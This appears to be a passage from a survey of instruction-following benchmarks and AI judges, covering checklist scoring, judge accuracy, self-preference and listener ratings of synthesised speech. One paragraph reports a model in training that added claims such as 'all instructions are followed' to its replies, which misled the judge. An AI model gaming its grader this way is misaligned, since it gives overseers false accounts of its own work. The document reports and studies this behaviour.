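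The scores also depend on which model writes the checklist. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote new checklists for the same descriptions, every system's score fell by 5 to 9 points, but no system moved more than one place in the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro Image had led Grok Imagine by 1.6 points on the descriptions used in this comparison, but trailed it by 0.1 with GPT-5.4's questions. The ranking is fairly stable, but the score of 85.5% of requirements met depends partly on Gemini's questions.

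Ban and colleagues also tested the dependency rule by training two image models, one with the rule and one without it. The reward for both combined the checklist score with a measure of visual appeal. A judge model compared the two models' images for 1,000 descriptions, and the model trained without the rule won 45.8% of the time. This suggests that the rule makes the checklist a somewhat better guide to image quality.

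### Requirements in sequence and with conditions

Text instructions have dependencies too. In ComplexBench, which Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, introduced, people wrote 1,150 instructions with 5,306 yes-or-no questions. The instructions combine requirements in three basic ways, which can also be nested inside each other:

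- *And* requires everything at once, such as a summary in bullet points of under 100 words.
- *Chain* sets tasks in order. For example, the model gives the year of the *Mona Lisa*, then its background, and then its impact.
- *Selection* sets a condition. For example, the model describes a painting in English if it shows an animal and in Chinese if it doesn't.

For questions that a program can answer, a language model picks out the relevant part of the output and the program checks it. GPT-4 answers the rest. The dependency rule then adjusts each answer. If *r* is the original answer to question *q*, the adjusted answer *r*′ is 1 only if *r* is 1 and so are the answers to all the questions on which *q* depends:

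*r*′(*q*) = *r*(*q*) × product of *r*(*p*) over every question *p* on which *q* depends

In a selection, every question about the chosen branch depends on whether the model chose correctly. A well-written English description of the *Mona Lisa* therefore fails all the questions about that branch. In a chain, the questions about each task depend on the questions about the previous task.

The table shows the adjusted requirement-level scores for four models from 2023 and 2024.

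| Model | And | Chain | Selection | Chain and selection | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.1% | 76.6% | 76.5% | 67.5% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.6% | 78.0% | 72.4% | 60.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.5% | 64.4% | 56.1% | 50.5% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.8% | 59.2% | 54.6% | 48.4% | 63.8% |

The scoring rule causes some of the drop in scores that led Wen and colleagues to conclude that models struggle with chains and selections. Suppose a chain has three tasks with one question each, and a model gets each task right 90% of the time, independently. Without the rule, it would score 90%. With the rule, a task counts only if the earlier ones succeeded, so the average is (0.90 + 0.81 + 0.73) / 3, or about 81%. The score is 9 points lower even though the model is just as good at each task. For comparison, GPT-4's score fell by 11.5 points between *And* and *Chain*.

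The rule is reasonable when a later task uses the result of an earlier one, but it is harsh for the *Mona Lisa* chain, where a paragraph about the painting's impact can be excellent even if the year is wrong.

Wen and colleagues checked whether the adjusted scores matched people's overall preferences. People compared 500 pairs of outputs and chose the better one or a tie. Checklist scores matched their choices 61.4% of the time when dependencies were included and 57.4% when they were not. Scores from a judge model that simply rated each output from 1 to 10 matched 51.2% of the time. Including dependencies therefore raised agreement by about 20 pairs, a modest gain.

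Models can also score well on conditional instructions by guessing. When people wrote instructions with two branches, they made the first branch correct about 70% of the time, so a model could do well by always choosing it. Wen and colleagues therefore grouped each instruction with extra versions that had different conditions, so that each position was correct equally often. For example, they replaced the *Mona Lisa* with a painting of a galloping horse. They gave credit only if a model met every requirement in every version in a group. On instructions with nested conditions, GPT-4 did this for 14.9% of the groups.

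### AdvancedIF

AdvancedIF, which He and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, tests models on instructions closer to those in real conversations. It has 1,645 conversations in three parts. Each conversation in the first part has a single long instruction with at least six requirements. In the second part, the requirements are scattered over several turns, so a model has to use what the user said earlier. The third part tests whether models follow system prompts, which are instructions a developer gives a model before the user's conversation begins.

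Experts wrote every prompt and checklist by hand. For the longer conversations, they talked with a language model and then wrote a final message. The expert who wrote a prompt also wrote its checklist of up to 20 questions, and other people reviewed the checklist. He et al. kept only prompts on which a model's final reply had broken an instruction. This makes the benchmark harder than ordinary use, so a score of 75% doesn't mean that a model fails a quarter of ordinary instructions.

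OpenAI's o3-mini judges whether the final reply meets each requirement, and the benchmark reports how often it meets all of them. The table shows He and colleagues' results for three models from 2025.

| | Single instruction | Several turns | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 402 | 736 | 507 | |
| Questions per checklist | 7.4 | 6.1 | 9.8 | |
| Turns per conversation | 1.0 | 7.7 | 11.2 | |
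| GPT-5 | 86.9% | 73.9% | 72.8% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 73.3% | 67.3% | 74.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.9% | 61.8% | 53.8% | 63.8% |

All three models score at least 10 points lower on conversations with several turns than on single instructions. These conversations have the shortest checklists, so the number of requirements can't explain the drop. The more likely reason is that the models fail to use information from earlier messages.

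Newer scores come from developers. As of June 2026, LLM Stats' *AdvancedIF* page lists 85.0% for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 and 71.4% for its MAI-Code-1-Flash. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a paper on training open models, reports 62.9% after a stage of instruction-following training that added 17.4 points.

Such scores are comparable only if they use the same judge and the same rule for combining requirement results, and LLM Stats doesn't specify the rule. GPT-5's average of 77.9% is an all-met score, so it isn't directly comparable to Qwen3-4B's requirement-level score of 77.8% on single instructions. On single instructions, GPT-5's all-met score is 86.9% and Qwen3-4B's is 41.1%.

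The combining rule also affects training. He and colleagues used model-written checklists to reward Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. Its average score on AdvancedIF rose from 51.4% to 58.1% when it was rewarded only for meeting every requirement, and to 53.6% when it earned partial credit for each requirement met. These averages favour the stricter reward, but the test also counted only responses that met every requirement, and partial credit did better on conversations with several turns (64.4% against 56.4%). He and colleagues report an average of 55.7% for a mixture of the two rewards, but their scores for the three parts of the test average 52.8%, which would make the mixture the worst of the three rewards.

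### What a checklist leaves out

A checklist covers only the requirements that somebody thought to write down. Early in training, He and colleagues' model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its replies, which sometimes misled the judge model. No user had asked for replies without such remarks, because nobody expected them. After noticing the problem, He and colleagues added two questions to every checklist, asking whether the reply was free of such artefacts and whether it was complete. They report that this solved the problem.

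Some omissions are deliberate. He and colleagues avoided prompts that mainly test factual knowledge, and the hiking checklist has no question about whether the walking times are correct. A user would disagree with a perfect score if a hike listed as three hours took seven. ComplexBench does include questions about whether an output is factual and completes the basic task. A question about task completion would catch the one-word answer "config", which passed a program's check without explaining any code.

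Most checklists also give every question the same weight. In the hiking example, forgetting to underline the headers lowers the score as much as recommending hikes in the wrong region. Some benchmarks report a separate score that accounts for priorities. *STAIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow complex instructions, reports that GPT-4.1 has a requirement-level score of 83%, an all-met score of 61% and a priority-based score of 70% on a benchmark called CFBench. However, somebody has to decide which requirements are important, and users may disagree.

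Dependencies between questions unintentionally give some questions more weight than others. In Ban and colleagues' training data, a description has 18.5 questions on average, and the question with the most dependents has about six. If that question asks about an object the image lacks, its dependents fail too, and the score falls by more than a third. This is sensible when the object is the main subject. But the weight depends on how many details the description gives, so a missing background lamp described in detail can lower the score more than a missing person in the foreground described plainly.

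Overall quality is harder to put into questions. A reply could meet all seven hiking requirements and still read like a filled-in form, and an image can contain every object in the right colour and still look badly composed. Recraft V4 came fourth on Ban and colleagues' checklists but 29th in the public votes. The researchers suggest that people sometimes care more about an image's appearance than its details.

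Their training experiments also show that the two qualities can conflict. When they trained a Stable Diffusion model only to score well on a system that predicts people's preferences, its checklist score fell by about 14%. Training it only on the checklist raised that score by 8% but did not improve two measures of preference. With FLUX.1, another image model, a reward that combined the checklist with one of these measures raised the checklist score by 10.5% and the preference measure by 3.5%.

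## How reliable are AI models as judges of whether an instruction was followed?

In most benchmarks, a judge model answers the checklist questions that a program can't, so its mistakes affect the score. Researchers therefore test judge models by giving them outputs that people have already graded and comparing the models' verdicts with the human ones.

### How is a judge tested?

In the simplest test, the judge sees an instruction, an output and one requirement, and decides whether the output meets that requirement. Raw agreement with people is again misleading when most answers are the same. In one recent test set, people marked 74.6% of the requirements as met, so a program that always answered yes would agree with them that often.

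*Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging two figures: the share of met requirements that the judge accepts and the share of violations that it catches. The program that always answers yes would score 50%. Another measure is the F1 score for violations, which combines *recall* (the share of violations that the judge catches) with *precision* (the share of its objections that are right):

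F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an output violates 25 of 100 requirements, and the judge flags 20 as violated, of which 15 are real violations. Its recall is 60%, its precision is 75%, and its F1 is 0.67. It matches human verdicts on 85 of the 100 requirements but misses 10 of the 25 violations.

A judge can also rank several outputs for the same instruction, which matters in training because the model learns from the outputs that score higher than others. Kendall's correlation measures how accurate the ranking is. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.

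### Why can a good ranking of systems hide bad verdicts?

Benchmarks mostly rank systems, and a judge can do this well even if many of its single verdicts are wrong. Suppose system A meets 80% of requirements and system B meets 60%, and the judge gets each verdict right only 70% of the time. It will pass some violations and fail some requirements that were met:

A's score = 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 62%

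B's score = 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 54%

The gap shrinks from 20 points to 8, but A still comes first, and over thousands of requirements it nearly always will. We can rely on this ranking only if the judge has the same error rates for both systems. If it accepted 90% of the met requirements from both systems, but 10% of A's violations and 70% of B's, B would score 82% and A 74%.

Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, found that two AI judges, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and the open model Qwen3-VL, ranked image systems similarly but often graded single images differently. Their benchmark asks 14 systems to draw scenes in which a law of nature has changed. When the prompt also stated the visible result of the change, the judges' rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.94. But when scores were sorted into five grades, the judges gave the same image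 the same grade only 70.7% of the time. The systems were also fairly easy to rank, because Gemini's average scores ran from 0.21 for the worst to 0.76 for the best. The judges differed more on the order of open systems with similar scores.

A high correlation between rankings is therefore enough to rank models roughly, but not to justify using each verdict as a training reward or to decide which outputs customers see.

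### Text judges miss violations

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 842 instructions, some with earlier conversation turns or a system prompt. For each instruction, one of 16 language models wrote eight outputs. Two people then checked the outputs against every requirement that had no checking program, and an inspector settled their disagreements. One output counts as better than another only if it meets every requirement the other meets and at least one more, so nobody has to decide whether a missed word limit is worse than a wrong tone.

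| Judge | F1 for violations | Ranking correlation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.660 | 0.572 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| GLM-4.6 (open) | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | 0.335 | 0.238 |

These judges differ mainly in how well they find violations. On the requirements that outputs met, they all have high F1 scores, between 0.84 and 0.91, but 74.6% of the requirements in this test set were met, so a judge that always answered yes would score about 0.85.

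The human scores are a high standard because they come from a new team that followed the same procedure, including the inspector. One person reading alone would probably do worse. The pairs in the ranking test are also clearer than usual because Wen and colleagues dropped the 28.8% of pairs that reviewers found ambiguous or wrong.

The judges did best on numerical and format requirements, and worst on style and on fitting the answer to a described situation. They did worse on instructions with chained steps, conditions or many requirements. Better outputs were also harder to judge, so a judge validated on last year's models may be less accurate on this year's, which make fewer and less obvious mistakes.

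Most judges did worse when asked for an overall comparison without a checklist. Gemini 3 Flash's ranking correlation fell from 0.572 to 0.513, and DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 0.395 to 0.288. Dedicated reward models, which developers train to score answers by general quality, did much worse, with the best reaching 0.133.

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, concentrated on disputed verdicts. They collected instructions and human-checked requirements from existing benchmarks, including AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, and had nine open models write the outputs. They produced the labels in three steps:

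1. Four judge models answered each whole checklist, and the researchers discarded every requirement on which all four agreed.
2. The same four judged each remaining requirement separately. The 2,034 on which they now agreed became the Easy set.
3. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four judges' arguments about the rest. The 1,452 on which these two agreed became the Hard set, and the researchers discarded the others.

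The table shows balanced accuracy, so guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | – | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (open) | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-235B (open) | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7% |

GPT-4o is little better than chance on the Hard set, which contains only requirements that four strong models had disagreed on. This is worrying because many published benchmarks use GPT-4o as their judge, but these scores are weak evidence of how reliable its ordinary judgments are.

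The way the labels were made also affects how the judges rank. The Hard set favors o3, which chose all of its labels. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a disadvantage, because Claude was one of the four judges in the first two steps. Those four disagreed on every Hard item, so at least one of them was wrong each time. Gemini 3 Pro had neither role, so its 83.0% is easier to interpret. Pan and colleagues also had two people check 160 labels from both sets. They agreed with 85%, so some of the "errors" in the table may be correct verdicts.

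Pan and colleagues tested four judges on each type of requirement. Most did worse than their average on requirements about topic limits, format, general quality, task completion and persona. GPT-4o had particular trouble with requirements about order, such as sorting a list by date. It judged 61.3% of these correctly, compared with 94.7% for gpt-oss-120b. Format was among the easier types in IF-RewardBench. It may look harder in Pan and colleagues' test because their first filter removed the simple cases.

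### How much does the judge's prompt matter?

*FollowBench* (2023) reports an early test of GPT-4 as a judge. Three experts decided whether each of 100 outputs met all its requirements, and GPT-4 judged the same outputs using three different prompts.

| What the prompt asked GPT-4 to do | Agreement with the experts' majority |
|---|---|
| Read the instruction as it grew one requirement at a time, then check each addition | 88% |
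| The same, without the earlier versions of the instruction | 79% |
| Rate the output's overall quality from 0 to 10 | 67% |

The last prompt asks for a quality rating instead, so wording alone doesn't explain the fall from 88% to 67%. The researchers counted any rating above 5 as meeting every requirement, although a good answer can easily miss one. The difference between 88% and 79% is a better measure of the prompt's effect, but it amounts to nine outputs out of 100. The experts agreed with one another 85% of the time, but the researchers compared GPT-4's verdicts with a majority vote, so the figures don't show that GPT-4 was better than an expert.

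Lei and colleagues found that two judges may need different prompts. In early trials, Qwen3-VL sometimes gave high scores to ordinary-looking images that were supposed to show something impossible. They therefore told Qwen3-VL to look for flaws and score harshly, and told Gemini to excuse minor flaws. Using different prompts may have made both judges more accurate, but a difference between their scores could then come from the prompt or from the model.

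### Image judges overlook defects

An AI judge that knows what an image should contain may report seeing it when it isn't there. In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by hiding the image prompt from the vision model that examined the image. For the prompt "Three dogs", a language model wrote the question "How many dogs are in this image?" The vision model answered, and the language model compared the answer with the prompt. When Hayes and colleagues also showed the vision model the original prompt, it did worse on some kinds of error because it tended to confirm what the prompt said.

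Hayes and colleagues tested the method on images from five systems, with prompts that target 27 kinds of failure, such as wrong colours and garbled text. It agreed with people's pass-or-fail labels 67.4% of the time, compared with 57.7% for VQAScore, an older measure. VQAScore gives a vision model the whole prompt and estimates how likely the image is to match it. Hayes and colleagues counted any score above 0.9 as a pass.

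Neither figure is impressive, because people passed only about a third of the images, so a checker that failed every image would agree with them about two-thirds of the time. The exact baseline depends on which prompts the agreement figures include. Hayes and colleagues report near-human performance on counting objects and on long text, but people had failed every image in those two categories, so the results show only that the method can reject bad images there, not that it can recognise good ones. On surreal scenes, the method disagreed with people more than half the time.

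These were older open models. *ImagenWorld* (Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge generated and edited images, and had three people rate each image on the same four criteria. It compared each person's ratings with the average of the other two, and treated the judge in the same way. This comparison is fairer than MINT-Bench's, which gave the judge an advantage.

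The first two columns of figures are Spearman correlations. The last column is the judge's average rating minus the average human rating, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Criterion | Between people | Judge and people | Judge minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.67 | 0.70 | −0.07 |
| Visual appeal | 0.55 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| Coherent content | 0.50 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Freedom from defects | 0.64 | 0.59 | +0.06 |

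The judge agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other on everything except defects. It was too lenient about unreadable text, glitches at the edges of objects and misaligned layouts. If a user asks for a poster with a legible address, an unreadable address is also a failure to follow the instruction, and a judge that checks only whether the poster has an address will miss it.

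### Do judges favour their own company's models?

Google's models judge many benchmarks in which Google's systems also compete. A judge shows *self-preference* if it gives outputs from its own model or company more credit than they deserve. Self-preference is a reasonable concern, but the evidence for it is weaker than it may seem.

Lei and colleagues had two people grade 500 images from Google's Nano Banana Pro and 500 from FLUX.2, an open system. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalizes a difference of one grade on the five-grade scale much less than a difference of four.

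| Judge | Agreement on Google's images | Agreement on FLUX.2's images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.835 | 0.584 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.736 | 0.754 |

Gemini clearly agreed with people more about Google's images, but kappa doesn't show whether its scores were too high or too low. If Gemini had inflated the scores of Google's images, it would probably have agreed with people less about them. It might be better at interpreting images from a related model, or it might have erred by scoring FLUX.2's images too high.

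Kappa also depends on how the grades are spread, so it can differ between two sets of images even when the judge is equally accurate on both. Qwen3-VL's similar scores make it less likely that FLUX.2's images were harder to grade in general, but they don't rule out a difficulty specific to Gemini, which also had a different prompt. With only one system from Google and one from elsewhere, the comparison can't separate the effect of the company from differences in style or quality.

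A direct test would compare the judge's average score with people's, first for its own company's outputs and then for everyone else's:

Self-preference = (judge − people, own company) − (judge − people, others)

ImagenWorld's results show no sign that the Gemini judge favours Gemini's images. Four systems attempted all of ImagenWorld's six tasks. Averaged over the tasks, the judge scored Gemini's images about 0.035 below people's ratings, BAGEL's about 0.03 below, and those of GPT-Image-1 and OmniGen2 less than 0.01 below. The gap for Gemini's images was therefore about 0.02 larger than the average gap for the other three systems.

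Lei and colleagues' scores don't suggest that Gemini favors Google's image models either. On prompts that stated the visible result, Gemini scored images from Google's Nano Banana Pro 0.09 higher than Qwen3-VL did, but it was similarly more generous to ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 (by 0.10) and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 (by 0.08). The two judges gave Google's older Nano Banana the same score.

These results are about images, and a language model may behave differently when it grades its own prose. The text benchmarks offer little direct evidence on this. The ranking test in IF-RewardBench compares only outputs from the same model, which keeps writing quality roughly constant but can't show whether a judge prefers one model's outputs to another's. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first in ComplexIF, where it was also a judge, but checking whether it favored its own outputs would require human grades for the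 same set.

### What can audio judges hear?

In *Improving Text-to-Audio Instruction Following*, Kuan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can tell which sounds a clip contains and in what order. They joined short recordings of single sounds into clips of two, three or four sounds. The table shows the results for the best judge, the small open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

| Sounds in the clip | Each sound detected | All sounds detected | Whole order right | All sounds and order right |
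|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 94.7% | 89.5% | 99.7% | 89.1% |
| Three | 94.0% | 83.2% | 93.2% | 77.5% |
| Four | 92.0% | 70.9% | 81.2% | 57.6% |

The judge detected individual sounds almost as well in the longer clips as in the shorter ones. Its score for detecting all of them fell mainly because there were more chances to make a mistake. If four independent verdicts are each right 92% of the time, all four will be right about 72% of the time. Judging the order of the sounds did get harder in the longer clips. The questions seem to have been about sounds that were in the clips, so the test provides little evidence of how often the judge reports a sound that isn't there.

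Joined recordings are also unusually clean. On AudioCaps, a collection of everyday recordings in which sounds can overlap, the same judge correctly identified both the sounds and their order in only 51.8% of clips.

Kuan and colleagues also compared the judge with people on generated audio, which it would have to grade in practice. The judge and the people agreed on 89.8% of verdicts about whether a sound was present. They agreed on 93.5% of verdicts about order, but only among clips where all the requested sounds seemed to be present. For an instruction such as "rain, then a door, then passing cars", this judge is useful for finding missing sounds but less dependable for scoring whether every requirement was met.

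Speaking style is harder for AI models to judge. In the speech tests described earlier, Gemini models often relied on the words instead of the voice, and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with audio professionals much less often about whole instructions than about single attributes.

Nonverbal sounds in speech combine the two problems. A judge that can identify a cough in an isolated clip may still miss a short sigh in the middle of a sentence. It also can't rely on a transcript, which usually omits the sigh. High agreement on rain and doors is therefore poor evidence that a judge can check an instruction to sigh before the last word.

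### Do separate questions help?

A judge can answer a checklist all at once or one question at a time. The second method takes more computation, because the judge must reread the instruction and the output for every question, but Pan and colleagues found that it was much more accurate. When GPT-4.1 wrote an explanation before each verdict, its balanced accuracy was 82.2% for separate questions and 70.4% for whole checklists. Without the explanations, both figures were about 7 points lower.

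RubricEval's design exaggerates the advantage of asking separate questions. An item entered the Easy set only if the four judges disagreed when they answered the whole checklist and agreed when they answered separate questions, and GPT-4.1 was one of the four. On the Hard set, which has less of this problem, separate questions raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 59.0% to 63.2%. Qwen2.5-32B, which wasn't one of the four, rose from 57.6% to 62.8%.

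Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025) found in *IF-CRITIC* that the better method depends on the judge. The table shows the average of the F1 scores for met and violated requirements over four test sets.

| Judge | Separate questions | Whole checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.857 | 0.855 |
| o4-mini | 0.832 | 0.849 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.796 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.794 | 0.771 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.736 | 0.712 |

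The models that don't reason at length before answering did better when asked about each requirement separately. Most reasoning models did slightly better when given the whole list at once, perhaps because it helps them see how the requirements relate. For a strong reasoning model, separate questions may therefore not be worth the extra computation.

Asking each question separately may still make scores more consistent between judges. Pan and colleagues had three judges score the same outputs from a small Qwen model. When the judges answered a whole checklist at once without explanations, the requirement-level score ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. When they answered each question separately with explanations, it ranged from 62% to 74%. That 12-point range is wider than the gaps between most models in a typical results table.

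### Using several judges

Using several judges helps most by showing which verdicts to trust. Pan and colleagues tested four judges on 506 human-labelled items on which judges had disagreed in earlier trials. When all four agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time. When they disagreed, a majority vote was right only 69.5% of the time, worse than o3 alone at 79.9%. Accuracy rose to 85.4% when two reasoning models read the arguments and only the verdicts they agreed on were kept. An obvious approach is to accept unanimous verdicts and have people review the rest.

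Asking one judge several times is simpler but helps less. In IF-RewardBench, a majority of five votes raised GLM-4.6's ranking correlation from 0.422 to 0.484, but Qwen3-32B's only from 0.285 to 0.296. Repeated votes reduce random errors but not consistent ones, such as always overlooking a certain type of violation.

### Training a judge for the task

IF-CRITIC is a judge with 14 billion parameters that its developers trained to check instructions. They built the training data from real user instructions and about 110,000 outputs:

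1. DeepSeek-R1 wrote five critiques of each output, with an explanation and a verdict for every requirement.
2. Two other models checked the critiques, and the researchers discarded any that failed.
3. For length limits, a program counted the words or characters, and DeepSeek-R1 revised its critique to match.
4. A majority vote settled each verdict. With five critiques, at least four had to agree, or the researchers dropped the requirement.

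IF-CRITIC first learned to imitate the resulting critiques. It then learned from pairs of critiques that differed only where one had a wrong verdict, which focused training on its mistakes. Wen and colleagues tested four of the filtering steps by removing them, and removing the counting program made the most difference. This suggests that a judge model learns to count better from a program than from another judge.

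The table compares IF-CRITIC with Gemini 3 Pro answering separate questions. The scores are again the average F1 for met and violated requirements.

| Test set | IF-CRITIC | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| EvalCritic | 0.867 | 0.816 |
| TRACE | 0.841 | 0.818 |
| CFBench | 0.861 | 0.864 |
| Multi-IF | 0.895 | 0.930 |
| Average | 0.866 | 0.857 |

IF-CRITIC's small overall lead over Gemini 3 Pro depends on which test sets are included. IF-CRITIC has its biggest advantage on EvalCritic, which its own developers made, while Gemini has its biggest advantage on Multi-IF, where programs supply the correct answers. Matching Gemini 3 Pro with a model this small is still a good result, because judging is a large part of the cost of training.

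The developers also used IF-CRITIC's verdicts as the reward for training Qwen2.5-7B. This raised the model's score on the first turn of Multi-IF, which is scored without a judge model, from 76.1% to 81.9%. Training with QwQ-32B, a larger general model, as the judge raised the score to 78.6% and took about three times as long per step. The developers acknowledge that IF-CRITIC may still favour longer answers or those that resemble its own. It also learned mostly from DeepSeek-R1, so it may miss some of the same errors that DeepSeek-R1 does.

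### Correcting a judge with human labels

People can grade a sample of the outputs to measure how often the judge is wrong, and researchers can then adjust the score. Let *a* be the share of met requirements that the judge accepts and *b* the share of violations that it wrongly accepts. If the judge's overall pass rate is *s*, the estimate of the true rate is:

True rate = (*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

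In the earlier example, the judge was right 70% of the time, so *a* is 0.70 and *b* is 0.30. System A's score of 62% becomes (0.62 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 80%, which is its true rate. This correction increases the margin of error. Dividing by 0.40 turns an error of 1 point in the judge's pass rate into 2.5 points, so evaluators need many more outputs when the judge is poor. Errors in the estimates of *a* and *b* add further uncertainty.

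Researchers can also use human labels to set the cut-off for a judge that gives graded scores. Lei and colleagues used 150 images to decide what score should count as a recognisable picture. A cut-off of 0.5 matched people's verdicts 94% of the time, against 83% for 0.4 and 86% for 0.6. The 94% figure is probably slightly too high, because they chose the cut-off and measured its accuracy on the same images.

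A correction based on one system's outputs may not work for another's. Gemini's verdicts matched people's much less closely on FLUX.2's images than on Google's, so a sample of only Google's images would have made the judge look too reliable. Each system needs its own human-graded sample, and the work has to be repeated when a company retires the judge and a new model replaces it.

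## Do listeners hear what the instruction asked for?

The most direct way to test whether synthesised speech follows an instruction is to play it to people, because programs and judge models are substitutes for human listeners. In September 2025, Lin and colleagues released E-VOC (Expressive VOice Control), which contains more than 60,000 human ratings of synthesised speech. The speech came from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-TTS, two sizes of the open system Parler-TTS, PromptTTS++, and UniAudio, a general audio model.

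Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight everyday texts with neutral wording. The researchers paired these with instructions for four tasks.

| Task | Example | How they measured it | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs of degree | "Speak in a Very High tone" | Instruments for loudness, pitch and speed; listeners for emotion, from 1 to 5 | 17,482 |
| Graded emotion words | An "ecstatic" tone | Listeners, from 1 to 5 | 29,295 |
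| Speaker's age | A child's voice | Listeners choose child, teenager, adult, elderly or unclear | 3,597 |
| Stress on one word | Stress on "Sundays" | Listeners choose one word or "unclear" | 10,811 |

### Degrees of loudness and emotion

GPT-4o-mini-TTS was the only system that reliably turned "slightly", "very" and "extremely" into ordered steps. Its speech sped up at each step from "extremely slow" to "extremely fast", its loudness covered a wide range, and its high and low voices were clearly separate. Both Parler models varied their loudness only slightly, and PromptTTS++ hardly varied it at all. Listeners also heard stronger emotion from GPT-4o-mini-TTS when the adverb was stronger, while the other systems' steps were weaker and sometimes reversed.

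The evidence for loudness, pitch and speed comes only from instrument readings. It shows that the recordings changed in the right order, but not that a listener would notice each step.

The second task used five words each for happiness, sadness, anger and surprise. The happiness words ran from "satisfied" through "content", "happy" and "overjoyed" to "ecstatic". GPT-4o-mini-TTS was again the only system with reliable control over all four emotions. The order of the words came from a lexicon in which people had rated the intensity of written words, and some of its rankings are debatable. It puts "surprised" (0.93) above "stunned" (0.82), so a system that made "stunned" stronger would score worse, even though many actors would do the same.

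### Age and stress

The table shows how listeners judged GPT-4o-mini-TTS's attempts at each age, with 180 ratings for each request.

| What listeners heard | Child requested | Teenager requested | Adult requested | Elderly person requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A teenager | 51 | 46 | 28 | 10 |
| An adult | 121 | 133 | 150 | 163 |
| An elderly person | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

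The instruction had some effect. Listeners heard a child or a teenager 58 times when the request was for a child, and 28 times when it was for an adult. The voices sounded younger, but rarely like a child's. The system's preset voices probably explain much of this, since an instruction can change how an adult voice speaks more easily than it can make that voice sound like a child's.

No other system did much better overall. The larger Parler model had the highest accuracy at 29.4%, compared with 28.9% for GPT-4o-mini-TTS. A system that always sounded adult would score 25% if every listener recognised the voice as adult. Small differences between systems mean little, because each requested age covers only about 36 recordings and ten people did all the age ratings.

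For stress, GPT-4o-mini-TTS scored highest, at 26.5%. Listeners had about seven options, an average of six words plus "unclear", so guessing would score about 14%. The Parler models and PromptTTS++ scored between 13% and 15%, and UniAudio scored 4%. A score can fall below the guessing rate when listeners clearly hear stress on a different word.

GPT-4o-mini-TTS seems able to adjust the delivery of a whole sentence, but not to reliably change who is speaking or emphasize a single word. This may describe the results better than Lin and colleagues' conclusion that speech systems can follow some broad styles but struggle with fine control. One system managed the fine distinction between "very" and "extremely", yet every system did badly on the obvious difference between a child and an adult.

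### How much of the gap comes from the listeners?

Lin and colleagues took recordings with known answers from public speech collections and mixed them in with the rest. The listeners' kappas of 0.17 to 0.44 come from these recordings, which also show how often listeners answered correctly. That accuracy affects how to interpret the systems' scores.

| | Guessing | Best system | Listeners on recordings with known answers |
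|---|---|---|---|
| Stressed word | 14% | 26.5% | 41.1% |
| Speaker's age | 20% | 29.4% | 59.0% |

Listeners found the stressed word in only 41.1% of the check recordings, even though the researchers had kept only raters who did well on them. We should therefore expect a system that places stress as clearly as those recordings to score about 41%. GPT-4o-mini-TTS scored nearly halfway between guessing and this realistic maximum. The maximum is approximate because the check recordings contained other sentences and speakers.

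Listener error explains much less of the failure on age. Listeners recognised the age in 59% of the check recordings, and when GPT-4o-mini-TTS was asked for an adult voice, they heard an adult in 150 of 180 ratings. They also heard an adult 163 times in voices that were supposed to be elderly, and since they can usually recognise an adult, confusion doesn't explain this.

The ordered steps in emotion also hold despite the low kappas. Each average combines many ratings, and random disagreement between raters would make the steps less distinct in every system. It would be unlikely to create a consistent order in only one of the five.

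### Why disagreement limits automatic measures

Lin and colleagues suggest using their ratings to train and validate an automatic judge. But a judge can't closely match ratings that don't match each other. Suppose the correlation between two listeners' ratings is *r*, and researchers average the ratings of *k* listeners. If the listeners' errors are independent, the reliability of the average is *R*, and even a perfect measure of what people typically hear can't be expected to correlate with it by more than √*R*:

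*R* = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With *r* = 0.2, the limits are:

| Listeners per recording | Reliability of the average | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

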